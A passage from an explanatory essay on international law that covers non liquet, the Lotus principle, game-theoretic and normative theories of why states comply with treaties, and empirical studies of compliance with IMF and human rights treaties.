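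The Australian jurist Julius Stone answered Lauterpacht a year later in *Non Liquet and the Function of Law in the International Community*. He accepted that no tribunal had squarely declared a *non liquet* in thousands of cases over more than 150 years. But technology and politics were changing so fast that he thought it would be a miracle if no gaps had come up. It follows that judges must sometimes have made new law while claiming to find it. If they may never declare a *non liquet*, they have a duty to make law for states that never gave them that power. Stone thought a court should sometimes admit that there is no rule and leave the states to negotiate. In 1974 Gerald Fitzmaurice, by then a former judge of the International Court, asked whether lawyers were really prepared to accept judges making law so that there would always be an answer.

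The record is weaker evidence for Lauterpacht than he supposed. States choose which disputes to submit, and they may withhold those in which the court would have to invent the law. Even when a court rules, it may leave the main problem to the parties. In 1997 the International Court of Justice told Hungary and Slovakia to negotiate a settlement over dams on the Danube, and they still had none when Morita wrote twenty years later. He suggests that this was a *non liquet* in practice.

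But when one party claims compensation, declaring a *non liquet* has much the same result as ruling against it. In 1898 the American navy cut a British company's telegraph cables near Manila. Britain later admitted that no rule required compensation, but asked a tribunal to lay one down. The tribunal reasoned from the rules of naval warfare and held that the navy had been entitled to cut the cables. If it had declared a *non liquet*, the company would still have received nothing. Because refusing to answer can favor one side, there is good reason to insist on an answer when two states have submitted a dispute for decision. An advisory opinion has no losing party, so Stone's view seems stronger there.

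### What does a lapsed rule leave behind?

Glennon's descriptions of what remains when a rule fails are hard to reconcile. According to the publisher's summary of *Limits of Law, Prerogatives of Power*, which he wrote after the Kosovo war, states were hopelessly divided over what the rules on intervention should be, and would judge interventions "more by wisdom than by law". That is close to a *non liquet*, because the old rule no longer settles the matter and there is no agreed replacement. The summary of his 2010 book *The Fog of Law* gives the general principle that international law has force when enough countries honour it, which leaves open what remains when too few do.

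Glennon is more definite in the abstract of his 2005 article, which Anderson reproduces. There he wrote that another *rule* replaces the violated one and permits "unrestricted freedom of action". In the abstract of his 2013 article, he instead wrote that a "freedom principle" fills apparent gaps, letting states act wherever no prohibition is established, and that lawyers must decide case by case whether a gap exists.

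The 2005 version is the hardest to defend, because governments that protest against invasions do not accept a rule permitting them. The 2013 version avoids this problem by treating the freedom as one that states had all along and that returns once the prohibition is gone. But it works only if the *Lotus* principle is law, and Glennon believes that all law depends on the consent of states, some of which reject that principle. He could instead rely on his 2003 essay, which argues that a state remains free unless it consents to a rule. A state would have that freedom even if there were no international law at all. This is what Tammelo and Kammerhofer mean by absence of law, and it comes with no legal permission.

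The end of one rule also seldom leaves states' conduct unregulated. If a fishing treaty falls into disuse, the general law of the sea still applies. Even if Article 2(4) had lapsed, humanitarian law would still forbid an invading army to massacre civilians.

### A satellite overhead

Older rules may cover a technology that no treaty mentions. In 1955 survivors of the atomic bombings asked the Tokyo District Court to declare the bombings illegal. The Japanese government replied that no rule applied to a totally new weapon. According to Morita, the court held in 1963 that the law also prohibits acts that judges find to be covered through interpretation of existing rules and analogy. It found the bombing illegal but awarded no compensation. Akande, Coco and de Souza Dias similarly describe international law as technology-neutral. Glennon is more doubtful, at least about cyber conflict. Lawfare,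 a national security law website, reports that he does not think the law is complete enough to answer the questions that arise there.

The first satellite, launched by the Soviet Union in October 1957, passed over many countries whose governments had not agreed to it. Aviation treaties gave each state control of the airspace above its territory but did not set an upper limit to that airspace, and no treaty mentioned outer space. If airspace stopped below the satellite's orbit and no other rule applied, the Soviet Union broke no law, whether the law permitted the launch or did not cover it. The countries below therefore could not claim compensation or take countermeasures.

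Now suppose one of those countries disables the satellite by a means that no rule forbids either. If the Soviet Union had a *right* to fly it there, the other government has violated that right and owes compensation. If the law neither permits nor forbids the flight, neither government has broken the law, and the Soviet Union has no legal remedy for losing its satellite. The *Lotus* principle alone leads to the same result, because it leaves both governments free to act. It would protect the satellite only if one state's freedom to act imposed a duty on others not to interfere, and the Court's remark about Kosovo suggests that it does not.

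Whether the law permitted the launch or was silent on it would matter more in court. If a country under the orbit sued, a court that followed the *Lotus* principle would declare the launch lawful, and other governments could cite the judgment as evidence of the law. If the court declared a *non liquet* instead, the country could keep pressing for a rule against overflight without having lost the case. In fact, governments did not object to satellites passing overhead, and in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 they agreed that all states were free to explore and use space. The treaty also required a state to consult the others before any activity that might seriously interfere with theirs, which the mere absence of a prohibition had not required.

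## What makes states comply when no one can compel them?

No police force enforces the Outer Space Treaty or the treaties on trade, fishing and diplomats, yet governments usually keep them. Scholars have offered two kinds of explanation. Some assume that a state keeps a rule when breaking it would leave the state worse off, and they look for harms that can arise without an enforcer. Others, whom *What Should We Ask Reputation to Do* calls constructivist, think that law shapes what governments value and want, which draws them to comply.

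### Four ways to match a rule

In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), the American law professors Goldsmith and Posner argue that international law is simply a product of states pursuing their interests, and that it does not pull a state towards compliance against its interests. In their view, four patterns of behaviour can look like obedience to law.

In a *coincidence of interest*, each state does what it would have done without any rule. Lawyers used to cite a custom that navies at war leave small coastal fishing boats alone. Goldsmith and Posner suspect navies often did so because the boats were worth little and took time to chase. Verdier and Voeten (*Precedent, Compliance, and Change in Customary International Law*, 2014) think custom is generally more consistent than this suggests, but accept that navies applied several supposed rules of sea warfare inconsistently.

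*Coordination* is a little different, because each state needs to know what the others will do. Two ships that meet head-on at sea must each turn to the right. Turning left would work just as well if everyone did it, so captains need a common rule, and once it exists none of them gains by breaking it.

In *cooperation*, each state is better off if both keep the rule than if neither does, but would do better still by cheating while the other complies. For example, many governments would like to protect their own farmers with tariffs while selling freely abroad.

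The last pattern is *coercion*, in which a strong state makes a weaker one do something against its interests. Brazil agreed to give up the slave trade in an 1826 treaty with Britain but then largely ignored the treaty. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian ports to seize slave ships, and Brazil shut down the trade.

To show that law can restrain a state without an enforcer, we have to look mainly at cooperation problems, in which each side is tempted to break the rule. When states' interests coincide, the rule has no practical force, and when one state coerces another, the coercing state is a kind of enforcer. Game theorists call the cooperation problem a *prisoner's dilemma*. Verdier and Voeten explain that scholars use it as the hard case because if a rule can hold despite that temptation, we can more readily conclude that it affects what states do.

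Goldsmith and Posner think that pairs of states can sometimes solve this problem but doubt that large groups can. Andrew Guzman, another American law professor, argued in reply that there is no theoretical reason to think international law ineffective, whether between two states or many, in a review called *The Promise of International Law*. He built his own theory on the same kind of premises as theirs. According to the political scientist Thompson, Guzman tried to show that states often comply even if they are selfish and have no particular affection for international law.

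### Reciprocity, retaliation and reputation

In *How International Law Works* (2008), Guzman named three costs that a state may face for breaking a rule.

The first is *reciprocity*, which means that the injured state stops keeping its side of the bargain. Suppose two neighbouring states let each other's boats fish in their waters. If one shuts out the other's boats, the other will probably do the same. Even if it doesn't want to punish its neighbour, it has no reason to go on sharing its fish for nothing.

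*Retaliation* is a response that the injured state makes to punish the violator, but would rather avoid. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union then threatened tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that mattered in the next presidential election. These tariffs would also have made orange juice more expensive for European shoppers. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, before the European ones took effect.

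Guzman uses *reputation* to mean what other states infer from a state's record about whether it will keep its promises. A government that has always repaid its loans can borrow more cheaply. Similarly, a state with a good record gets more in return for its promises because the other side values them more. A state that breaks its promises risks losing this advantage, and Guzman relies heavily on that risk to explain compliance. Brewster, a law professor who reviewed his book, writes that in his account reputation can pull a state towards compliance even where reciprocity and retaliation are too weak to do so.

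### When is the future worth enough?

All three costs come after the gain from cheating, so they deter only a state that cares enough about the future. Game theorists work out how much is enough by supposing that two states face the same prisoner's dilemma repeatedly.

Suppose two states have agreed to limit their catch in a shared sea. In a year when both comply, each gets 3. If one cheats while the other complies, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the agreement has broken down and both overfish, each gets 1. If there were only one year, both would cheat, because each would get 5 rather than 3 if the other complied, and 1 rather than 0 if the other cheated.

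Now let them fish every year, with no fixed last year, and suppose that each plans to comply until the other cheats and to overfish for ever after that. A state that cheats gains 5 − 3 = 2 this year. From next year on, it gets 1 instead of 3, so it loses 2 every year. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the state puts on next year compared with this one. A loss of 2 next year then counts as 2*d* today, the same loss a year later counts as 2*d*², and so on. Added up, these losses come to 2*d*/(1 − *d*). The state complies if they are at least as large as the gain:

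2*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 2, which means *d* ≥ 0.5.

In general, the threshold is the gain from cheating divided by the difference between the cheating and breakdown payoffs, which here is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1). The penalty is now the value of the cooperation that the cheater loses, whereas in the one-shot inequality the theorist had to supply a number for it.

This argument depends on three assumptions. First, there is no last year that both sides can foresee. If there were, both would cheat in that year because nobody could punish them afterwards. They would then have nothing to lose by cheating the year before, and so on back to the start. Second, the injured state is willing to carry out its threat. Here it is, because once the other side overfishes for good, the injured state does better by overfishing too (1 rather than 0). Third, the payoffs stay the same from year to year. At a weight of 0.9, the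 lost cooperation is worth 18, so a state that could gain more than 18 by cheating once would do it even if it were certain to be caught. If cheating could put the other side out of the game, the cheater would face no later loss.

The calculation also assumes that the injured state notices at once, which is often untrue. Suppose that it detects cheating in any one year with probability *q*. The expected loss is then *q* times the old one, and the state complies if

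*q* × 2*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 2, which means *q* ≥ (1 − *d*)/*d*.

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is (5 − 3)(1 − *d*)/(*d*(3 − 1)). A state that weights next year at 0.9 will comply if the chance of detection is at least 0.11, and one that weights it at 0.6 will comply if the chance is at least 0.67. So a patient state will comply even when monitoring is quite poor, while an impatient one will comply only if it expects that others will probably catch it. The same thresholds apply to a state that plans to cheat every year until someone notices.

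This version assumes that evidence does not build up over time, so a state that cheated undetected last year can no longer be caught for it. It also assumes that nobody accuses an honest state by mistake. Both assumptions are doubtful in practice. Evidence that builds up makes cheating riskier, but false accusations can end an agreement that both sides have kept, which makes the agreement worth less to begin with.

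Punishing forever is also unrealistic because it hurts the punisher too. If the two states go back to complying after three years of overfishing, the cheater loses only 2(*d* + *d*² + *d*³). The chance of detection then has to be at least 0.41 rather than 0.11 at a weight of 0.9, and at least 0.85 at a weight of 0.6. A more forgiving agreement is more likely to survive an accident, but it needs better monitoring.

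The weight *d* reflects both a leader's patience and her chance of still being in office next year. Suppose a prime minister would weight next year at 0.9 if she were sure to be in office, but thinks she has a one in three chance of losing power before then and does not care what happens to her successor. Her weight falls to 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, and the chance of detection needed to deter her rises from 0.11 to 0.67, even though the country and the treaty are the same.

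### Who will punish, and for what?

When an agreement between two states breaks down, the victim suffers, but so does the cheater. In a fishing treaty with ten parties, nine states that resume overfishing because the tenth cheated are mostly punishing one another. Goldsmith and Posner doubt that large groups can cooperate because of this sort of difficulty. The economist George Norman and the international lawyer Joel Trachtman replied with a model in which cooperation among many states can last. Verdier and Voeten note that this result depends on conditions including the number of states, the information they have, how often they deal with one another and how much they value the future. The disagreement is therefore about how often real conditions are favourable, which mathematics cannot settle.

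Reciprocity cannot help enforce some treaties. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, requires its members to arrest people the Court wants for crimes such as genocide. In June 2015 South Africa let Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, leave the country despite the Court's warrants. Other members would have gained nothing by letting a suspect go in response. Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008) objects that none of Guzman's three costs really applies to such a treaty.

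Even where reciprocity is possible, officials may not practise it. The law of state immunity protects governments from being sued in foreign courts. Verdier and Voeten recount that in the 1920s an American court granted this protection to a trading ship owned by the Italian state, although Italian courts had for decades denied it to foreign governments engaged in business. Polish courts said they would protect only governments whose courts protected Poland in return, but then protected governments whose courts plainly did not. To apply their rule consistently, Polish judges would have had to keep track of what courts everywhere were doing.

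Retaliation also hurts the state that retaliates, so each state would prefer another to do it. A country that stops trading with the violator loses sales and may achieve little. Verdier and Voeten note that economic sanctions without broad support are often ineffective because the trade moves to other countries. The problem is worse if the violator is strong. Antigua and Barbuda, which has about 100,000 people, won a WTO case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to withhold up to $21 million a year in protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property. The United States could ignore a penalty of that size and kept its restrictions, and Antigua had reason to fear the American reaction if it used the permission.

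That leaves reputation, which seems to need no punisher, because other states can protect themselves by refusing to trust a cheat. But Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that its effects are weaker and more complicated than most theorists suppose. In their account, other states do learn from a breach, but only about agreements that become burdensome for similar reasons and that the violator values no more than the one it broke. If a country breaks a treaty on river pollution during a recession, its neighbours should expect it to neglect other costly environmental treaties in the next recession, but they have little reason to think it will abandon a military alliance that keeps it safe. Downs and Jones conclude that all but the newest states have several reputations.

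If a state has a separate reputation in each field, a breach in one does little damage in the others, but a good record in the others doesn't make up for the breach. A state that depends on trade may have a great deal to lose from a reputation for breaking trade agreements in particular.

Brewster (2009), in *Unpacking the State's Reputation*, argues that because governments make a state's decisions, how far reputation deters a breach depends on how much the people in office care about exclusion from future agreements. A prime minister who may soon lose power may care little. Other states also have to decide what to infer from the breach. If voters throw out the government that broke the treaty, its conduct may be a poor guide to the next one's, and the country may lose little trust. Reputation then does little to penalize either the ministers responsible, who have left office, or their successors.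 Brewster adds that a record of keeping treaties is different from being a good global citizen, since a country can avoid breaking environmental treaties by joining hardly any.

Governments can also limit the damage to their reputations by disputing what they did. Morse and Pratt (2019) describe how a state accused of a violation first denies it or calls it an accident. If that fails, the state plays down the violation or promises to respect the rule from now on, so that others will not expect a repeat. They illustrate this with Sweden and Israel, two democracies accused of breaking the rules against torture. The reputational damage from a breach therefore depends partly on how well the government argues.

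Verdier and Voeten suggest that states may also comply with customary rules to avoid setting a precedent. A state that benefits from a rule may keep it because others could copy a breach, and enough breaches could end the rule. Unlike retaliation, this doesn't require another state to take on the burden of punishing the violator. But the same reasoning gives a state that dislikes the rule a motive to break it openly. Verdier and Voeten expect such a state to announce that the law has changed, rather than plead a small exception, to give its breach the greatest possible effect. A breach can set a precedent only if other states learn of it, and reciprocity, retaliation and reputation likewise can do little about a violation that nobody discovers.

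### Outcasting

In "Outcasting" (2011), Hathaway and Shapiro proposed another way to enforce rules without police. Outcasting means denying a lawbreaker the benefits of cooperating with everyone else. Medieval Iceland, for example, had courts and written laws but no king, army or police. If a man defied a judgment, a court could declare him an outlaw. His neighbours then had to refuse him food, shelter and passage off the island, and anyone could kill him without penalty.

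States also use this method, but without killing anyone. In 1991 a committee of the wildlife trade treaty, which Glennon had wanted to strengthen to protect elephants, recommended that members stop trading protected species with Thailand. Thailand passed a new wildlife law the following year, and the committee lifted the suspension. Similarly, the WTO can let a country that has won a case withdraw trade benefits from the loser.

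Outcasting has an advantage over the breakdown in the fishing example. If nine states exclude the tenth from their ports and markets but keep to their own quotas, they still get their 3, and only the cheater loses. States that the cheater didn't injure can also exclude it, which helps when the victim is weak. Hathaway and Shapiro use outcasting to answer the old objection that international law is not law because nobody enforces it by force. They think people who make this objection overlook other kinds of enforcement.

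Excluding violators works only if there is a benefit to withhold, and states cannot shut a polluter out of a cleaner atmosphere. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, dealt with this problem by restricting trade. Members had to stop trading in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed outside, so a country that wanted to import them had a reason to join. Exclusion is also weak against a state whose cooperation everyone else wants. Shutting the largest economy out of world trade would cost the others about as much as it cost the violator. The threat of exclusion may also deter some governments from joining a strict treaty at all.

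### States that would comply if they could

All of this assumes that states break rules deliberately. Abram Chayes, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes rejected that assumption in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They thought most states mean to keep the treaties they join. A government joins a treaty because it wants what the treaty offers, and following the rules then takes less time and effort than weighing the costs and benefits afresh in every case. Officials also tend to think they ought to do what their country has promised.

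Chayes and Chayes argued that states usually fall short of a treaty because it is ambiguous, because they lack the means to carry it out, or because the change takes longer than the negotiators allowed. A poor country may ratify a treaty on endangered species and then have no money for customs inspectors, and threatening it with sanctions will not provide them. Chayes and Chayes therefore recommended a "managerial" approach, in which the parties report on what they are doing, discuss problems, settle disputes about meaning, and give help where it is needed. They regarded sanctions as costly, rarely used and often ineffective. They thought states comply mainly because they want to remain members in good standing of the organisations that now run much of international life, without which a modern state can do very little.

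The Montreal Protocol supports, up to a point, the view that states comply when they are helped rather than punished. In 1995 Russia, whose economy was in ruins, admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending production of certain ozone-destroying gases. The other parties negotiated a new timetable rather than treating this as a crime, and foreign donors helped pay to close the factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000. But the parties also restricted Russia's exports of the gases, and Russia could not expect the money unless it cooperated. It is hard to say how much of the result came from the help and how much from the pressure.

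A defender of the cost theory can reply that help only lowers the cost of compliance. This is true of Russia's factories, but it is less convincing for a government that does not know how many boats are fishing off its coast. That government has not chosen to cheat, so it is not comparing the gain from cheating with the penalty, and a larger penalty would change nothing until somebody counted the boats. Chayes and Chayes seem to explain such states better. Their account is weaker where a capable government faces a large temptation, though they did not deny that deliberate violations happen.

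### Rules that governments accept as fair

Thomas Franck declared Article 2(4) dead in 1970, but he later asked why powerful states obey rules that nobody can enforce. In *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990), he argued that some rules have a "compliance pull," which governments feel when they believe that a rule came about, and is applied, according to accepted principles of right process.

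Franck named four properties that strengthen a rule's pull toward compliance. One is *determinacy*, or how clear the rule is. A government that catches 15,000 tonnes of fish will find this harder to justify under a limit of 10,000 tonnes than under a duty to fish responsibly. *Symbolic validation* comes from ceremony and tradition, such as the formal presentation of an ambassador's credentials. *Coherence* means that the rule treats like cases alike and fits the principles behind other rules. *Adherence* means that the rule is connected to the accepted rules about how states make and interpret law.

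Franck's list of properties keeps his account from being circular, because we can examine how clear and consistent a rule is before we look at who keeps it. If we knew that a rule was legitimate only because states obeyed it, we could not also explain their obedience by its legitimacy. But the same properties also raise the cost of a violation. Violations of a clear rule are easier to recognise, so other states can more easily agree on a response. If governments turn out to keep clear rules more often, that result would fit both Franck's account and Guzman's. To separate the two, we would need a case in which a rule was clear and fair but nobody could detect or punish a breach.

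### Courts, voters and protesters

These theories often treat a state as if it were a single person. Harold Koh, who like Abram Chayes served as the State Department's legal adviser, objected to this in "Why Do Nations Obey International Law?" (1997). He described a three-step process. Governments, companies and campaigners first *interact*, for example in a lawsuit or a negotiation. This produces an *interpretation* of what the rule requires. Then a country *internalises* the rule by making it part of its statutes, court decisions and official routines. After that, breaking the international rule also means breaking domestic law, and many officials who have never read the treaty will apply it because it is their job.

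The United States, for example, put its rules on state immunity into a statute in 1976, and American judges have since applied it without asking the State Department to weigh the diplomatic advantages of each case. Verdier and Voeten note that when the country wanted to strip certain governments of immunity for supporting terrorism, it had to amend the statute, and even then the exception depended on a presidential designation. Internalising a rule in domestic law therefore makes compliance steadier, but it also makes it harder to punish other states by suspending the rule, which weakens the reciprocity on which Guzman's account relies.

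South Africa is a harder case for Koh. It had written the Rome Statute into its own law, and while al-Bashir was in the country, a South African court ordered the government not to let him leave, but he left anyway. The next year, the Supreme Court of Appeal held that the government had acted unlawfully. When the government tried to withdraw from the Rome Statute, another court stopped it because parliament had not approved. Making the treaty part of domestic law turned al-Bashir's escape into a domestic scandal and kept South Africa in the treaty, but it did not get him arrested. Koh acknowledged that theories based on self-interest work best for trade and arms control, where states are still the main players.

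In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the American political scientist Beth Simmons argued that a human rights treaty can help people press their own government to comply. They have a reason to do so, while other states have little reason to punish a government for mistreating its own people. A treaty may put a subject on the national agenda that the government would have left alone, and it may give lawyers something to rely on in court. It may also encourage people to organise, because they have a better chance of success when they claim a right their government has already accepted. Simmons expected the effect to be largest in partly democratic countries, because people in a secure dictatorship want the rights but cannot safely demand them, and people in an established democracy mostly have them already. Researchers have since tested this prediction statistically.

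Japan signed the UN convention on discrimination against women in 1980, after pressure from women's organisations. It had to change its employment law before it could ratify the convention, and in 1985 its parliament passed an equal opportunity act without any threat from a foreign government. The act was mild, and on hiring and promotion it only asked employers to try to treat women equally.

Domestic pressure need not favour the treaty. Voters may care more about jobs or security than about a rule they have barely heard of. Morse and Pratt (2022), in *Strategies of Contestation*, divide a government's image at home into morality, performance, lawfulness and allegiance, and argue that leaders choose how to answer an accusation in order to shape that image. A leader whom foreigners accuse of breaking a treaty might therefore admit it and say he was putting his country first. If his supporters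 value loyalty more than legality, the breach could win him votes.

### Is everything a cost?

A defender of the cost theory can reply that all these accounts describe costs of violation. Losing an election is a cost, and so are shame and the trouble of changing an established routine. On this view, if a government keeps a treaty because its courts require it to or because its officials would feel bad about lying, then breaking the treaty would have cost more than keeping it.

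The trouble with this reply is that it fits any outcome. When a government could gain by secretly breaking a treaty, the theorist can explain compliance by saying that its conscience was worth more than the gain, and cheating by saying that it was worth less. Brewster makes this complaint about reputation. She writes that scholars treat it as an *error term*, which in statistics is whatever a model leaves unexplained, and that this makes the rationalists' claims "invariably correct". Crooked Timber's *International Law Again, Part II*, a response to a later book by Posner, makes a related complaint about interests. It finds his version of rational choice too vague to explain much, because he describes the national interest as a mixture of "security, wealth and similar goods" and never really settles what else belongs in it.

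We can still use an empty theory to organise a discussion and to remember to ask what a government stood to gain and lose, but it cannot support Glennon's conclusion about law. He argued that a rule does not bind states if they have failed to make breaking it costly. If conscience and habit count as costs, states may have made the rule costly to break simply by coming to believe in it, without any sanctions. "A rule binds only where breaking it costs more than keeping it" would then mean little more than "a rule binds where states keep it". Glennon therefore needs a narrower list of costs, even though the list he gave includes disgrace, and with a narrower list his claim could be wrong.

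Such a version would first have to exclude every cost that the theorist infers from the behaviour he is trying to explain. He would need to estimate the gain from a breach, the chance of detection and the likely penalty without looking at what the state did. He would also have to establish what the government believed about each of these, for example from its documents. Otherwise he could explain any behaviour he failed to predict by saying that ministers had miscalculated.

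He would also have to leave out the sense of obligation and the force of habit, because Franck, Koh, and Chayes and Chayes offer these as the alternative. And he would have to treat what the state wants as fixed. Guzman does this openly. If joining a treaty on whaling gradually persuades a country that whales should not be hunted, it gives up less each year by complying, and the inequality correctly predicts compliance. But the treaty has changed what the country wants, as the constructivists said it would.

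Domestic politics is the hardest factor to classify. Lost votes and court-ordered fines are real losses that theorists can estimate in advance, so they could consistently count them. But if they do, they can no longer infer that a rule is weak because other states' sanctions are weak, since the penalty may come from inside the country. Glennon worried about a world without an authority above the states. A version of the cost-of-violation argument that tests this worry should count only what other states do to the violator, including refusing to make agreements with it later.

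This narrow version could turn out to be false. Suppose satellites track every boat in the shared sea, and the system fails. Every government knows that repairs will take a year and that nobody will be able to reconstruct the catches afterwards. If the narrow version is right, catches should jump wherever fish are worth more than the effort of landing them, then fall back when tracking resumes. If habit and domestic law explain compliance, most fleets should stay within their quotas, at least at first. Franck would expect governments that thought their quotas fair to comply better than the rest. Simmons would look for a difference between countries where fishing communities can take a ministry to court and countries where they cannot. A state that had always overfished because it could not count its boats would keep overfishing whether or not the satellites were working.

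## What do studies of treaty compliance show?

No one has run an experiment that removes a treaty's monitoring to see which states still comply, so researchers rely on records of which states joined a treaty and how they behaved afterwards. These records can mislead because states choose which treaties to join. A government that signs only treaties requiring what it already plans to do will comply, but its compliance doesn't show whether the treaty had any effect. Social scientists call this the *selection problem*, and most of the disagreement about the evidence is over how well each study deals with it.

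### Easy music and hard music

In the early 1990s several scholars, including Chayes and Chayes, reported that states mostly kept their treaties although hardly anyone enforced them, and concluded that enforcement mattered little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states may comply because their treaties require little of them. They compared this reasoning to that of a school board member who supports cutting the music budget. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a better-funded one, hears similarly few mistakes in both, and concludes that orchestras don't need to rehearse. She overlooks the possibility that her own district's orchestras have switched to easier pieces.

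For treaties, the equivalent of difficulty is *depth*, or how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues argued that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement, and illustrated this with a model of two countries that would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent. The more the two agree to cut, the more each could gain by cheating, and this gain grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. If each country gives next year 0.95 times the weight of this year, a 5 per cent cut will hold as long as cheating is punished with two years of high tariffs. Larger cuts need longer punishments, and beyond 37.19 per cent even permanent punishment is not enough.

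In the fishing agreement, two years of lost cooperation are worth 0.95 + 0.95², or about 1.85 times the treaty's yearly benefit, while losing cooperation for ever is worth 0.95/0.05, or 19 times. So as the cut grows from 5 to 37 per cent, the gain from cheating once rises from less than twice the yearly benefit to 19 times.

If the model is right, states should strengthen enforcement as they ask more of one another. Trade agreements seem to fit this pattern. Under GATT, the agreement that preceded the WTO, a country that lost a case could veto the ruling, and members used sanctions only once. The negotiations that created the WTO lowered trade barriers much further and made retaliation automatic unless every member objects. European governments also gave their Court of Justice more power to punish violations when they deepened their union in the 1990s. By contrast, Downs and colleagues thought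 in 1996 that the Montreal Protocol looked shallow, because most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals had come before ratification. They conceded that a few arms treaties from the end of the Cold War looked deep but had little enforcement.

This pattern favours the cost theory, since negotiators who wanted more from each other made sure that cheating would have serious consequences. It is not conclusive, because governments that are keen on integration may want both low barriers and a strong court, so the court may not be the reason they comply. Downs and colleagues do establish that a high rate of compliance with easy treaties is very weak evidence that states would keep hard ones.

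### The IMF's rule on foreign payments

A rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, is a good test of whether states comply without reliable enforcement. Under Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty, a government must not restrict payments for current transactions. If an importer owes money abroad, for example, the authorities must make the foreign currency available. New members can delay accepting this obligation indefinitely, but acceptance is permanent. The IMF can stop lending to a violator but has rarely done so. Members worry that if they vote to punish another country, they will get the same treatment later.

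Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that governments which had accepted Article VIII restricted payments less often, even after she allowed for measurable differences between countries. She attributed this to markets. A government that accepts the rule stakes its reputation on following it, and traders and investors can take their business elsewhere if it doesn't. Governments complied more when others in their region did, which makes sense if a violator loses less business when its neighbours are violating too. They also complied more if they had a reputation for respecting the law at home.

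Simmons estimated that signatories of Article VIII were up to 27 per cent less likely to restrict payments, according to von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), which reanalysed the same data. The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. In the raw data, countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in about 26 per cent of the years observed, compared with about 76 per cent for countries that had not.

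But much of the change came before countries signed. Among countries that eventually accepted the rule, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent about four years beforehand. Holding other measured influences constant, von Stein found that countries that would sign within four years were 18 per cent less likely to restrict payments than other non-signatories, and could not distinguish them from countries that had already signed. The IMF contributes to this pattern because it usually urges countries to accept the rule only after they have lifted their restrictions.

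Some of the reasons for signing are also hard to measure, such as how strongly a finance minister believes in open markets. Von Stein therefore estimated the decisions to sign and to restrict payments together, so that unmeasured influences on signing could also affect restrictions. She concluded that the commitment itself did little to constrain states.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract states already willing to comply and still constrain them after they join. They also objected that von Stein's method relied on strong assumptions about how unmeasured factors were statistically distributed. They argued that selection explained little of the difference between the two studies' results.

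The fall in restrictions before signing is also ambiguous. A country might lift restrictions because it wants to sign, in which case the treaty would have caused the change even though the change came first.

One way around this problem is to study governments that inherited a commitment they might not have chosen. *When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (Grieco, Gelpi and Warren, 2009) found that Article VIII still discouraged countries from restricting payments after power had shifted to parties further to the left, which tend to be more willing to do so. This is probably the best evidence that the rule had some effect of its own, although a new government may also keep an old policy because changing it is difficult.

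If von Stein is right, the result fits the cost theory, since the rule had little effect when nobody punished violations. If Simmons is right, private traders penalized governments that broke the rule by doing less business with them. In that case, the narrow version of the theory, which counts only what other states do to a violator, would have wrongly predicted that the rule would fail.

### Do human rights treaties make things worse?

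The cost theory predicts that joining a human rights treaty will change little, since other states have little reason to punish a government for abusing its own people. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), Oona Hathaway tested whether such treaties work, using data on 166 countries over nearly forty years. The data covered genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's place in politics. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better records than those that had not. But once she allowed for other influences, ratification was quite often associated with a worse record than expected. She suggested that joining a treaty earns a government praise and relieves some of the pressure on it, and that where monitoring is weak, the government can get both benefits without changing anything.

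Selection may explain this result too, but in the opposite direction. In the IMF case, the worry is that the best-behaved countries are the ones that sign. In an article described by Washington Monthly, the political scientist Yonatan Lupu estimated states' preferences by adapting a method for placing members of the US Congress on a political scale. His results suggest that states that commit more abuses are more likely to join human rights treaties, and that the treaties do not cause the abuse.

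The measurements are also doubtful. Scholars score countries largely from the yearly reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department, and Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that the writers of these reports have become stricter. A monitor who once recorded only killings and disappearances may now also record beatings in police cells, so a country that has not changed gets a worse score than before. More countries have ratified the treaties over the same period, which makes ratification look harmful. When Fariss corrected for the changing standard, he found that ratifying the convention against torture was associated with better practices. *International Law in the Post-Human Rights Era*, though very pessimistic about human rights law, acknowledges that better reporting might account for some of the apparent decline in human rights.

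Simmons's results in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* support her expectation that a treaty's effects depend on domestic politics. According to Meyer's summary, ratification can improve a country's practices if the country has independent courts and organised groups that want it to comply. Meyer adds that some governments, often in new democracies, join treaties partly to constrain their successors, whose conduct may improve even if they never fully comply.

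On its own, Hathaway's finding fits the cost theory, because treaties with weak penalties seemed to achieve nothing. Later work makes that finding much less certain. Simmons's results count against the narrow version of the theory, because they suggest that a treaty changed what governments did even where other states were not punishing violators.

### Adding the studies together

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the largest attempt to combine the evidence. A search of 24,096 records found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect. Only 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, and they yielded 199 estimates covering 53 treaties.

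The studies measured very different things, from child labour to trade flows, so the team converted each result into a *Z-statistic*. This is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. A large positive value is strong evidence of an effect in the direction the treaty intended, and a value near zero means the researchers could not tell the effect from chance.

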